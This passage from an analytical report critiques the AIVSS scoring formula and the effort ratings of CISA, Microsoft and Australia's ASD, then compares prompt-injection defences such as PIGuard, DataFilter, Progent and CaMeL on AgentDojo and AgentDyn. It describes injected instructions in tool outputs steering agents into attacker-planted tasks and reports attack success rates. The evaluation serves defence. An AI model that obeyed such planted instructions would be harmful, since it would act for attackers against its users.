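With a factor sum of 9, *k* is 0.873, so the AIVSS score is 8.73 + 0.127 × CVSS. Each CVSS point adds about 0.13 AIVSS points. A gap of 1.8 CVSS points, like the one between EchoLeak's two scores, would shrink to 0.23 AIVSS points. Taken literally, the formula gives an AIVSS score of 8.7 even when the CVSS score is 0, meaning there is no vulnerability.

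The next table shows the CVSS score a flaw needs to reach each level at different factor sums, again with a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Factor sum | AIVSS points per CVSS point | Lowest CVSS score for high | Lowest CVSS score for critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | Any | 1.8 |

The recruitment agent might get a factor sum of 5, with 1 each for autonomy, language and non-determinism; 0.5 each for tools, context, opacity and persistence; and 0 for the rest. AIVSS would still separate this agent's minor flaws from its serious ones, but it would rate almost every flaw as critical in an agent with a factor sum of 9.

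Any flaw may be an emergency in an agent that can act alone with powerful tools and whose decisions nobody can trace, but the team that maintains the agent still has to choose which flaw to fix first, and AIVSS gives it little help. If the team rates the factors once for the whole agent and uses the same multipliers throughout, every flaw has the same *k*, and the AIVSS ranking is identical to the CVSS ranking apart from ties caused by rounding. AIVSS can change the order only between flaws in different agents, or between flaws in one agent if the assessor rates the factors separately for each flaw.

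### OWASP's warning about its own scores

OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal. It tells assessors not to average them or rank findings within a severity level, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 deserve equal priority. OWASP still considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful, because it crosses a boundary between levels.

This is mostly good advice, but following it leaves little of the scores' apparent precision. A team ends up with two unranked groups, one of seven examples and one of three. It also has to treat the boundary between them as meaningful, although changing one factor by half a step moves the memory example across it. The goal manipulation example is just as close to the lower boundary, because lowering one factor by half a step takes its score from 7.1 to 6.7, which is medium.

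The warning against averaging also applies to the formula, because dividing the factor sum by 10 averages ten ordinal ratings. The average counts the step from no autonomy to partial autonomy the same as the step from partial to full, and counts full autonomy the same as a full rating for opacity. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each type of risk (for example, persistence, context and opacity for memory manipulation), but the formula gives all ten the same weight.

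A companion tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, treats CVSS scores as ranked labels instead of doing arithmetic on them. It sorts findings first by whether assessors have confirmed a relevant risk factor and then by CVSS severity. Sorting also has a drawback, since a medium flaw in an agent with a confirmed risk factor ranks above a critical flaw in an agent that nobody has evaluated, but readers can at least see why. OWASP is also working on decision trees to use alongside the scores.

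### The mitigation factor

The last step of the formula multiplies the whole score by a factor that depends on the controls in place. The factor is 1.0 when controls are absent or ineffective, 0.83 when some exist but are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks, and 0.67 when they are effective, tested and consistently enforceable.

| Example | None or weak (1.0) | Partial (0.83) | Strong (0.67) |
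|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 10.0 (critical) | 8.3 (high) | 6.7 (medium) |
| Memory manipulation | 8.9 (high) | 7.4 (high) | 5.9 (medium) |
| Goal manipulation | 7.1 (high) | 5.9 (medium) | 4.7 (medium) |

Since no score can exceed 10, the "strong" label caps every finding at 6.7. No finding with that label can be high or critical, and all ten examples become medium. The "partial" label caps every finding at 8.3, so none can be critical.

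OWASP's definition of "partial" is too generous for such a large effect. It includes controls that nobody has validated, so a team that installs a filter and never tests it could claim the label. This conflicts with OWASP's default rule, which tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated controls. A manager who wants to release an agent has a reason to prefer the looser definition.

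"Strong" has a clearer definition, but OWASP doesn't specify how many attacks a control has to stop. One assessor might accept a filter that blocks 90% of test attacks while another requires 99.9%. Their scores for the orchestration example could be 6.7 and 8.3, or even 6.7 and 10.0.

The mitigation factor also affects the score more than the agent's ten ratings do. In the orchestration example, reducing all ten ratings to 0 would lower the score from 10.0 to 9.4, which is the CVSS score, because the formula never goes below that score before mitigation. Rating the controls as strong lowers the score from 10.0 to 6.7, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as the risk floor.

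A team can also get credit for the same control twice. Suppose a human has to approve everything the public relations agent does. If the assessor records this by changing autonomy from 1 to 0, the score falls from 8.9 to 8.4. If the assessor leaves autonomy at 1 and calls the approval rule a strong mitigation, the score falls to 5.9. Doing both gives 5.7.

OWASP set the floor at 0.67 because it judges that no control can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It calls the figure provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from organisations that use the system. Even a small change to the floor can alter a severity rating. If OWASP had chosen 0.70, the orchestration example would score 7.0 with strong controls and remain high.

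The mitigation factor measures how well a control works, which the basic procedure for ranking controls leaves out. But it doesn't measure how easy the control is to implement. A permission change that takes an afternoon and a redesign that takes a year can both get 0.67 if they are equally strong, so a team still has to estimate effort separately.

### The contributor survey

In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank its ten risks by severity. They put access control violation first, followed by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. Orchestration exploitation, tool misuse and memory manipulation ranked in the upper middle, and supply chain risk and identity impersonation in the middle. Untraceability and cascading failures ranked lowest, though contributors' explanations suggest they saw them as consequences of other failures rather than minor problems.

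This differs from OWASP's main list, which is supposed to rank the risks from most to least severe, as assessed by experts. Cascading failures is third on that list. Goal manipulation is last, and it also has the lowest score of the ten worked examples. That example is one mild scenario, in which an assistant with no tools gives inaccurate answers, so its score isn't a direct contradiction. But a team shouldn't use the example scores as a general ranking of the risks.

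The survey's respondents helped write the framework, so their answers are not really the external validation signal OWASP describes. OWASP also doesn't report how many people answered.

The averages for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as evidence that the risks are closely connected, and says it supports a weighted scoring method (although the ten factors have equal weights). The averages could also be close because respondents disagreed. If everyone gave the same ranking from 1 to 10, the averages would span the whole range. They would all be identical if half of the respondents gave one ranking and the other half gave its reverse. OWASP would have to publish the individual answers, or at least their spread, to show which explanation is right.

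### The case for AIVSS and the criticism

The main argument for AIVSS is that existing scoring systems were built for conventional software. Huang made this case for version 0.5 in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* and said that more than 100 experts from industry, academia and government had taken part. OWASP says that version 0.8 takes account of more than 1,000 public comments, and its review board includes Vassilev of NIST.

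The review was extensive, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. FIRST fitted the CVSS 3.1 formula to experts' ratings of real vulnerabilities, but OWASP doesn't describe doing the same for AIVSS.

The strongest practical argument for AIVSS is that it draws attention to the agent's design. When the score is much higher than the underlying CVSS score, OWASP advises teams to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the technical flaw. This makes sense for prompt injection, which a team often can't simply patch. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's aims over several conversations, and a shorter memory would make that harder.

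OWASP also says that patching alone will not materially reduce the score, which is true in the formula but not in practice. Lowering the CVSS score in that example from 2.1 to 0 only reduces the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 6.3, but a complete patch removes the finding, so there is nothing left to score.

Westcott is more sceptical of the whole system. He has a commercial interest as head of threat research at Spektion, which doesn't use AIVSS and sells a different way of finding risky software. He argues that most organisations don't know enough about AI security or their own agents to use AIVSS. Developers know more, but the factor ratings depend on how each customer deploys the agent.

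Westcott also doubts that teams can keep the scores current. OWASP wants a new assessment whenever a change might alter an agent's risk. Westcott counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them required a new assessment, a team would have to rescore a single vulnerability at least 15 times in about six months. The 3% is hypothetical, and many updates would leave ratings as coarse as 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, but someone would still have to check.

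OWASP requires only a CVSS 4.0 score as the starting point for AIVSS, so one of Westcott's objections, that it needs a published CVE entry, is wrong. OWASP scores its own ten scenarios without any CVE entries, and a team can do the same for a weakness it finds in its own agent.

Researchers outside the project have used AIVSS, though that isn't the same as testing it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses version 0.5 to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, eight of which reach the high level. That version averages the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. In one calculation, a CVSS score of 8.9 becomes an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. With the same inputs, version 0.8 gives 9.3, which moves the finding from medium to critical.

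The averaging formula would also rate OWASP's ten examples very differently, with one critical, six high and three medium. But it also has a serious fault: a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 in an agent with a factor sum of 0 would score only 4.3, as if the absence of agent features made an ordinary flaw less dangerous. Version 0.8 corrects this by keeping the score at or above the CVSS score before mitigation is counted, but this pushes most scores towards 10.

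An early proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS*, used another method, which weighted base ratings at 0.25, AI-specific ratings at 0.45 and impact at 0.30. A team that keeps AIVSS scores in its risk register therefore needs to record the version and all the ratings with each score, and recalculate old scores when the formula changes.

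## How ease of implementation is rated: CISA's goals and Microsoft's AI guidance

Unlike AIVSS, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates how hard controls are to implement. Its *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals Version 2.0* (2025) recommends 34 goals, or basic protections, to operators of critical infrastructure such as water and power companies, and rates each one for cost, impact and ease of implementation.

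| Rating | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: under 5% of the organisation's annual security budget | Moderate: 5% to 15% | High: over 15% |
| Impact | Low: prevents limited harm, which would leave the organisation able to support its mission | Moderate: prevents serious harm, which would stop parts of the mission | High: prevents severe or catastrophic harm, which would stop the mission |
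| Ease | Simple: a few months and minimal technical expertise | Moderate: 4 to 8 months, with moderate expertise or management involvement | Complex: close to a year or longer, with significant expertise, coordination and management involvement |

The impact levels mirror the low, moderate and high of FIPS 199, except that CISA rates the harm a goal prevents instead of the harm an attack causes. "Ease of implementation" replaced an earlier rating called "complexity", and CISA still defines it as a rating of difficulty. The levels are words like "simple" and "complex", so readers are unlikely to confuse which end of the scale is easier.

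The ease levels measure calendar time, not working days. Judged by time alone, a project that occupies ten people for three months is rated simple, while one that takes an engineer two days a month for a year is rated complex. It is also unclear which level a nine-month project belongs to.

CISA defines cost relative to each organisation's budget but publishes a single cost rating per goal, without saying what size of budget it assumed. A $30,000 product is a high cost for a company with a security budget of $100,000, a moderate cost for one with $300,000, and a low cost for one with $3 million. A team that knows its own budget can easily replace CISA's rating with a better one.

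### Three goals and their ratings

| Goal | Cost | Impact | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every account and process only the permissions it needs (least privilege) | Low | High | Simple |
| Keep backups and test that they can restore the system | High | High | Moderate |
| Manage the risks from outside companies that run the organisation's IT | Moderate | Moderate | Complex |

Backups cost more than managing outside companies but are easier to implement, so ranking the two by cost gives a different order from ranking them by ease of implementation.

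The impact ratings rarely help to rank the goals, because CISA rates 30 of the 34 as high-impact. Five of those 30 are also low-cost and simple, and all five concern passwords or permissions. Fourteen goals have a moderate cost and four have a high cost. Even if the other 16 were free, an organisation starting from nothing would need at least 14 × 5% + 4 × 15% = 130% of a year's security budget to meet all 34. It could spread the work over several years, and one purchase may serve several goals, but the ratings don't show which goals share costs.

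CISA doesn't name the people who assigned the ratings or describe how they did it. In an FAQ on an earlier version of its *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, CISA says it developed the goals from written comments, workshops, listening sessions and discussions with experts, but it doesn't say whether these outside contributors also rated the goals. CISA says version 2.0 adds "the logic behind each rating", but the document only defines the levels and doesn't explain why a particular goal is simple or complex.

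Some ratings have changed a lot. *CISA Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2023), a summary by NATaT, an association of US towns and townships, lists the older ratings. Fixing known vulnerabilities used to have the lowest cost rating and medium complexity, but is now rated high-cost and complex. Running a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities went from expensive and highly complex to low-cost and moderately easy.

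CISA reworded and merged goals between the versions, which may account for part of these changes. It also says that version 2.0 draws on three years of operational feedback, so the new ratings may well be more accurate. But the rating for known vulnerabilities seems to conflict with CISA's selection criteria, under which a goal should not be "cost-prohibitive" for small and medium-sized organisations. CISA's example of a goal that meets these criteria is a version of this one, keeping internet-facing systems free of flaws that attackers already exploit.

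### Do the ratings carry over to AI?

CISA warns that its guidance on cost, impact and ease applies primarily to IT infrastructure. The guidance may not apply to operational technology (computers that control physical equipment such as pumps) or other non-IT environments.

The warning doesn't mention AI, and an AI system runs on ordinary servers with ordinary accounts. Requiring a second login step for the recruitment agent's administrators takes about as much work as requiring one for a payroll system's, so CISA's rating should carry over. The same goes for backing up the agent's database or collecting its server logs.

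CISA's "simple" rating for least privilege is less safe to reuse for AI agents. A payroll clerk's job description largely determines which files she needs, but an agent that handles open-ended requests may need a different combination of tools for each one. Engineers therefore have to work out which permissions they can remove and test whether the agent still does its job. This may still take only a few months, but CISA's rating isn't evidence that it will.

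CISA's goals include no ease-of-implementation ratings to reuse for controls that act on the model itself. CISA said in 2024 that the goals did not yet explicitly address AI and that it was considering how they should. Version 2.0 still has no goal for prompt injection, poisoned training data or stolen weights.

### The Software Engineering Institute's numbers

Two years before CISA published its definitions, Tucker (2023), in *Quantifying Cross Sector Cyber Performance Goals (CPGs)*, proposed a way to put numbers on the goals. Tucker works at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. His method has four steps:

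1. Define each rating and how to measure it.
2. Set numerical bands for the levels.
3. Benchmark the bands against existing practice.
4. Update the scores as threats and technology change.

Tucker's lowest cost band is under $100,000 and his highest is over $10 million, though he notes that the figures could scale with the organisation. His complexity bands are based on time: low means less than six months, medium means six months to a year, and high means up to a year or more. A five-month project is low in complexity under Tucker's bands but moderate under CISA's.

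His impact bands are based on hours of downtime. A control has a high impact if the organisation has no more than four hours of downtime a year with the control in place, and a low impact if it still has more than 24. The bands cover availability but not confidentiality or integrity. EchoLeak could have exposed a company's email without causing any downtime, so the bands can't measure the value of preventing it. A company that hardly ever has an outage would also rate every control as high impact, even one that does nothing.

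The ratings mainly lack data. Tucker calls his bands "notional" and suggests benchmarking cost by surveying the top three products in at least three sectors, but he reports no results. CISA's version 2.0 has explicit definitions and bands, which correspond to his first two steps, but it doesn't report a benchmark either.

### Microsoft's effort labels for AI

CISA leaves zero trust off its list because many small organisations would struggle to implement it. Zero trust means verifying every request, even one from inside the organisation's own network. Microsoft runs a workshop that helps customers plan for it over 12 to 24 months and covers AI. Microsoft (2026) added guidance on AI memory in June.

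Each step in the workshop has one label for implementation effort and another for user impact. Microsoft's *Workshop Guidance* defines effort by the type of work:

- Low means that IT and security staff carry out targeted actions.
- Medium means that they have to run projects.
- High means that they need programmes with a continuing commitment of time or resources.

User impact is high if a large number of ordinary users have to do something.

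The table compares three steps that inspect or control what goes into a model. They come from Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI workloads in Defender for Cloud*, *Configure Prompt Shield for AI Traffic Inspection* and *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway*.

| Step | Effort | User impact | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on threat protection, which raises an alert when it detects an attack | Low | Low | Staff flip one switch for the whole subscription, then check which AI resources it covers and whether alerts arrive; users notice nothing |
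| Set up Prompt Shield, which inspects prompts on their way to a model | Medium | Medium | Staff configure several policies and describe the format of each model's conversations; users may have prompts blocked and need to know how to report mistakes |
| Set up an AI gateway, which all agents' calls to models pass through | High | Medium | Staff build new infrastructure, set usage limits and content rules, and connect networks and identity systems; developers have to reroute their agents, which may respond more slowly |

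The reasons are more useful than the labels because a team can compare them with its own situation. For example, a company that already has the gateway's infrastructure can see that much of the work is done.

The labels don't always follow Microsoft's definitions. Of 56 AI steps on a list from March 2026, 21 are labelled low-effort, 33 medium and only two high, which are the gateway and moving existing automated accounts to a new identity system. The reasons given for the gateway's label describe a large set-up project, not a continuing programme, and moving the accounts is also mostly a one-off job. Yet Microsoft gives a medium label to a review of AI alerts that analysts must do on a regular schedule. The labels seem to be based on the amount of work, which is arguably what a customer wants to know.

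Some low-effort ratings cover only the work of writing a rule. Microsoft rates requiring every agent to use its content safety software as low-effort because setting the requirement is a "policy and documentation task", and it describes the work for each agent as lightweight. If a company has 40 agents and each takes two days, the work would still take 80 working days. A manager who sees only the rating might underestimate this.

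The labels also leave out earlier steps. Turning on threat protection takes little effort, but the alerts are supposed to go to Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product, and setting up Sentinel for AI is a separate medium-effort step. Microsoft rates its AI security dashboard as low-effort too, but assumes the customer already uses the underlying security products. Prompt Shield requires a paid or trial licence, Windows devices registered with Microsoft's identity service, and two administrator roles, and customers also have to set up the inspection of encrypted traffic. A company that uses none of these products should count all the steps a measure requires before rating it as easy.

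### Australia's older ratings

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents* breaks down the burden of a control differently, rating 37 controls for potential user resistance, upfront cost (including staff, software and hardware) and ongoing maintenance cost. It also rates their effectiveness, from "limited" to "essential". The table still recommends blocking Flash, and the agency last updated its companion guide (Australian Signals Directorate, 2010) in February 2017.

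Rating the three burdens separately shows differences that a single ease rating would hide. Hunting for intruders already inside the network meets little user resistance, but both of its costs are very high. Blocking unapproved USB sticks and phones has a high upfront cost, and it meets high user resistance because employees notice it every day.

A team that started with the easiest controls in the table would install two of the least effective ones before any of the essential ones. Five controls have low ratings for all three burdens, and two of these, signature-based antivirus software and encryption between email servers, have only limited effectiveness. None of the eight essential controls has a low upfront cost, and five have a high one.

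The agency avoids this by telling organisations to start with the threats that concern them most and, for most threats, to implement the essential controls first. It replaced an earlier edition's column of numerical ranks with a suggested order for each threat because some readers misinterpreted the numbers.

Several of the controls are close to CISA's goals, so the two sets of ratings can be compared.

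| Control | CISA: cost, ease | Australia: user resistance, upfront cost, maintenance cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict privileges | Low, simple | Medium, high, medium |
| Block macros (small programs inside documents) | Low, simple | Medium, medium, medium |
| Train users | Low, moderate | Medium, high, medium |
| Require multi-factor authentication | Moderate, moderate | Medium, high, medium |
| Keep backups | High, moderate | Low, high, high |
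| Divide the network into segments | High, complex | Low, high, medium |

The agencies agree that backups and network segments are expensive, but CISA gives its lowest cost rating to restricting privileges and training users, while Australia rates the upfront cost of both as high. The disagreement could arise because the controls don't match exactly, because software has changed since 2017, or because the Australian table doesn't tie its cost levels to a share of the budget. Even so, a team's view of which controls are cheap would depend on which agency's table it used.

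### The parts of ease

Between them, the three schemes cover most of what makes a control easy or hard.

| Part | CISA | Microsoft | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cost | Separate licence label | Upfront cost |
| Staff time | Cost and ease | Effort | Upfront cost |
| Scarce skill | Ease | Only in some of the reasons | No separate rating |
| Changes to the model or application | No rating | Only in some of the reasons | No rating |
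| User disruption | No rating | User impact | User resistance |
| Upkeep | Cost and ease | Defines high effort | Maintenance cost |
| Dependence on a supplier | No rating | No rating, though the licence label is a hint | No rating |

The licence label appears in Microsoft's *Zero Trust Workshop*, the online tool customers use for planning. A low-effort step can still require an expensive subscription.

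CISA counts staff time twice, because it tells organisations to include support time in their costs and also bases the ease rating on the time a project takes. Upkeep is also counted under both cost and ease. If a team turns the two ratings into numbers and adds them, a control that needs a lot of labour or upkeep loses points on both.

None of the three schemes has a rating for changes to the model or application, which is their biggest omission for AI. Restricting an agent's right to send email, for example, may be quick, but someone then has to test every task that used to end with an email. Microsoft does mention such work in its reasons for the gateway.

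Supplier dependence matters because customers can't install some controls themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, writes its guidance on AI controls for specific roles in the supply chain. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) covers the controls that AI platform providers have to implement. The customer may only be able to ask for a control, check that it exists and wait if it doesn't.

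### Renting a model and training one

The rating depends a lot on who runs the model. Prompt Shield, for example, has built-in descriptions of the conversation formats used by well-known platforms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Microsoft's *Extend Prompt Shield to Custom Enterprise LLM Endpoints*, a company that hosts a customised model at its own address may have to define the format itself. The table compares the seven parts of ease for a company that rents a model from a well-known platform and one that trains and hosts its own.

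| Part | Rents its model | Trains and hosts its model |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Licence for Prompt Shield | The same licence |
| Staff time | Configures the policies | Also defines and tests a format for each model address |
| Scarce skill | An administrator who knows Microsoft's tools | Also an engineer who knows how the model sends and receives text |
| Changes to the model or application | None | Probably none |
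| User disruption | Some blocked prompts | Some blocked prompts |
| Upkeep | Adjusts the policies | Also updates the format when engineers change the interface |
| Dependence on a supplier | Microsoft and the model's provider | Microsoft |

Microsoft gives the extra step a medium effort label, the same as for setting up Prompt Shield in the first place. The renter therefore has one medium-effort step and the other company has two. An ordinal scale can't show whether two medium steps amount to a high one. (Microsoft rates the extra step's user impact as low because it doesn't change how people work, but those people can presumably have prompts blocked too, which is why the original step has a medium rating.)

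The difference could be smaller in practice, because a company that trains its own model might copy a well-known platform's format, and a company that rents a model might put it behind an unusual interface.

The comparison reverses for a control that changes the model. A company that trains its own model can retrain it to be less likely to follow instructions in documents, though this may take months of specialist work. A company that rents a model may have no access to the weights and can only ask the provider to retrain it. That company's list of controls needs a separate "not available to us" rating, because "high effort" would wrongly imply that the company could make the change itself.

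### Do the ratings predict actual effort?

These publications provide no evidence that their ratings match the time or money organisations spend. CISA, Tucker and the Australian Signals Directorate don't make that comparison, and Microsoft describes the tasks involved but doesn't give recorded hours. The Australian agency draws on its experience of responding to incidents and testing government systems, but that experience is probably better evidence of which controls stop attackers than of how much time or money they take to install.

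CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals Adoption Report* measures adoption of six of the goals, using vulnerability scans of 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations between August 2022 and August 2024. If simple goals spread faster than complex ones, that would support the ratings only weakly, because organisations also adopt controls when an insurer or regulator demands them, and a scan can show that a company fixed a vulnerability but not how long the fix took.

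It isn't clear how consistent the ratings are, either. CISA hopes that its definitions will make assessments more repeatable, but it doesn't report having two people rate the same goal independently. CVSS also has detailed definitions, but its users still disagree about scope.

The ratings are probably good enough to distinguish the easiest controls from the hardest. Changing default passwords, for example, is clearly easier than dividing a network into segments. When controls are closer in difficulty, a team would do better to try each one on a single system, record how many working days it took, and use that to estimate the time for the remaining systems.

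## Prompt-injection defences: rated effort against measured cost and protection

Prompt-injection defences are a good way to test whether a team should start with its easiest controls. They range in effort from adding a one-sentence warning to rebuilding the agent. Researchers have run many of them on the same tasks and recorded how many attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still does.

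All of these defences address one weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current language models "do not enforce a security boundary" between an application's instructions and untrusted content. Something other than the model therefore has to keep the two apart.

### From a warning to a new design

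The simplest defence is to warn the agent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a warning called a reminder, a sentence placed before each tool output with an instruction not to carry out any instructions in that output. Spotlighting wraps the output in markers and adds a system-prompt instruction never to follow instructions between them. A developer can add either defence by editing the code that assembles the prompt.

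A filter removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. PIGuard is a small classifier that scores each sentence and drops the ones it flags. DataFilter is a language model that reads the user's request and the text a tool returned, then removes any injected instructions and passes on the rest. The developer inserts the filter between the tools and the model without changing either.

Developers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions, as SecAlign does. Installing this defence means replacing the model, so a company that rents its model depends on the provider to do this.

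Other designs limit what the agent can do after it reads something malicious. Progent derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and blocks the rest. CaMeL, published in 2025, goes further and separates untrusted text from the power to act. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, which would work as follows if a recruiter asked the agent to send an interview invitation to the applicant whose CV had just arrived:

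1. A "privileged" model reads only the recruiter's request and writes a short program: open the CV, find the applicant's address, send the invitation there.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the CV to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return the address.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, so it knows that the address came from a CV.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy. The policy might let an invitation go to an address from a CV, but not another candidate's records.

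The privileged model never receives an instruction hidden in the CV, but the quarantined model does and may return the wrong address. The protection therefore still depends on a well-written policy for step 4.

CaMeL also needs an exact description of what every tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job. Writing the policies seems to take more work, as Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of one of their two benchmarks because it would have needed extensive policies for each set of tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says the programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

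### An ease label for 41 defences

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates 41 published defences for "compatibility cost", meaning how hard it is to fit the defence into an existing agent. Of these, 22 are rated low because they plug in from outside. Another 12 are rated medium, of which eight change the structure of the prompt and four replace the model. The other seven are rated high because they require large changes to the agent's structure, as CaMeL does.

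The label describes which part of the agent changes, not how long the change takes. Editing a prompt might take an hour and replacing a model might take months, but both are rated medium. Taken literally, the scale also rates a one-sentence warning as harder to install than a trained classifier. Microsoft labels setting up Prompt Shield, also a filter, as medium effort. Wang and colleagues based their ratings on a survey of the literature, not on experience installing the defences.

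### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the figures below come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles ordinary requests using simulated tools. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). Each test case pairs a user's task with one that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. Researchers also run the user's tasks without an attack to measure how much ordinary work a defence prevents.

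Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings, which have 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. They dropped the workspace setting because the agents struggled with its long documents, completing neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the cases. This omission matters because many office assistants handle long documents.

The table shows results without and then with each defence, against AgentDojo's fixed, hand-written attack. The compatibility labels follow Wang and colleagues' definitions. The SecAlign figures are weaker evidence than the rest because they come from *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense on AgentDojo Banking and Slack suites*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results.

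| Defence | Compatibility cost | Model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Running cost compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Medium | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 68.4% | 58.6% → 39.3% | – |
| Spotlighting | Medium | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 59.6% | 58.6% → 51.7% | 94% of the time |
| PIGuard | Low | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 43.9% | 58.6% → 0.0% | – |
| DataFilter | Low | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 64.9% | 58.6% → 12.6% | – |
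| SecAlign | Medium | Llama3-8B | 35.3% → 23.5% | 10.9% → 0.0% | – |
| Progent | Low | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 63.2% | 58.6% → 8.2% | 79% of the time |
| CaMeL | High | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 26.3% | 58.6% → 0.0% | 2.8 times the input text, 2.7 times the output text |

Wang and colleagues measured the running times on their own benchmark, AgentPI. CaMeL's figures are for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The same paper found that a filter which rewrites tool outputs used about half the usual input text but 2.7 times the output, so a plug-in defence still has running costs. Defences that use another language model to check the agent's work can be slow. One of these, Task Shield, took about three times as long as an undefended agent in Wang and colleagues' tests.

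Progent's 79% looks like a bonus, but Wang and colleagues explain that it saves time by refusing tasks early.

### What the defences cost in lost work

Each of the 57 tasks accounts for about 1.8 percentage points, so the reminder's apparent improvement is a single extra task. Ma and colleagues warn against interpreting small differences, since they didn't repeat the runs. Larger differences deserve more weight. The undefended agent completed 38 tasks and the agent with DataFilter 37, but the one with PIGuard completed 25 and the one with CaMeL only 15.

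PIGuard causes agents to fail some tasks because it deletes harmless sentences they need. The problem persists with a stronger model. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which Ma and colleagues describe as a frontier model, PIGuard reduced task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with its original implementation and policies and found losses in task performance of 25 to 51 points on all five models in their main comparison. This conflicts with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which reports that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance. A more capable model might write better programs in advance and lose less, but the five models show no clear trend. Most of them are small or fairly old, so these exact losses may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

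The staff time a defence adds can easily outweigh the effort of installing it. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 requests a month and a member of staff spends ten minutes on each one it fails to complete. At the rates in the table, DataFilter would add about three hours of work a month, PIGuard 38 and CaMeL 67. DataFilter and PIGuard have the same ease label despite this difference.

An attack also disrupts the user's own task, so a defence can prevent some of that disruption. When Ma and colleagues included the fixed attack, the undefended agent completed only 42.4% of users' tasks. It completed 53.2% with DataFilter, but 30.6% with PIGuard and 24.2% with CaMeL.

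### Do ease and protection pull in opposite directions?

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, an external plug-in, stopped the fixed attack as completely as CaMeL did. DataFilter and Progent, which also count as plug-ins under Wang and colleagues' definitions, prevented roughly 80% to 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while completing one or two fewer tasks. A team that chose DataFilter or Progent first because it was easy to implement would have done well.

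The results differ on AgentDyn, a successor to AgentDojo whose 60 tasks are more open-ended and cover software development, shopping and daily life. With Progent, the agent completed 6.7% of these tasks, down from 46.7% with no defence. DataFilter still reduced completion only slightly, to 41.7%, but 21.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 51.1% without it. In an earlier evaluation that Ma and colleagues cite, no attacks on AgentDyn succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent also completed no tasks, and an agent that took no actions would get the same scores.

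Defences that fix an agent's plan in advance are hard to apply to open-ended requests, which require the agent to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, nobody can write the plan before opening the list. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of their 41 defences can't support such tasks. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks used by Ma and colleagues leave the choice of action entirely to outside text, so AgentDojo makes defences that fix the plan in advance look better than they are.

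ROPE did much better on both attack success and task completion. It tracks where the sensitive parts of each tool call came from and blocks the call if they came from untrusted content. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it cut attack success to 2.1%, while task completion fell only to 43.3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, completion fell from 36.7% to 25.0%. AutoDojo and ROPE share several authors, so an independent test would be useful.

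The strongest conflict in these results is therefore between protection and usefulness. A team can learn little about either from an ease label, and it may not discover that a defence has made its system less useful until users complain.

The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of defence. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also completed slightly more tasks. Training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the models. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found a similar spread among 19 models, from 3.2% to 41.9%. Their benchmark gives agents 40 longer command-line tasks, with instructions planted in places such as files and terminal output. Models that scored better on a general knowledge test were only slightly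 more resistant, so choosing a more capable model is not a reliable defence.

### Is a cheap partial defence worth having?

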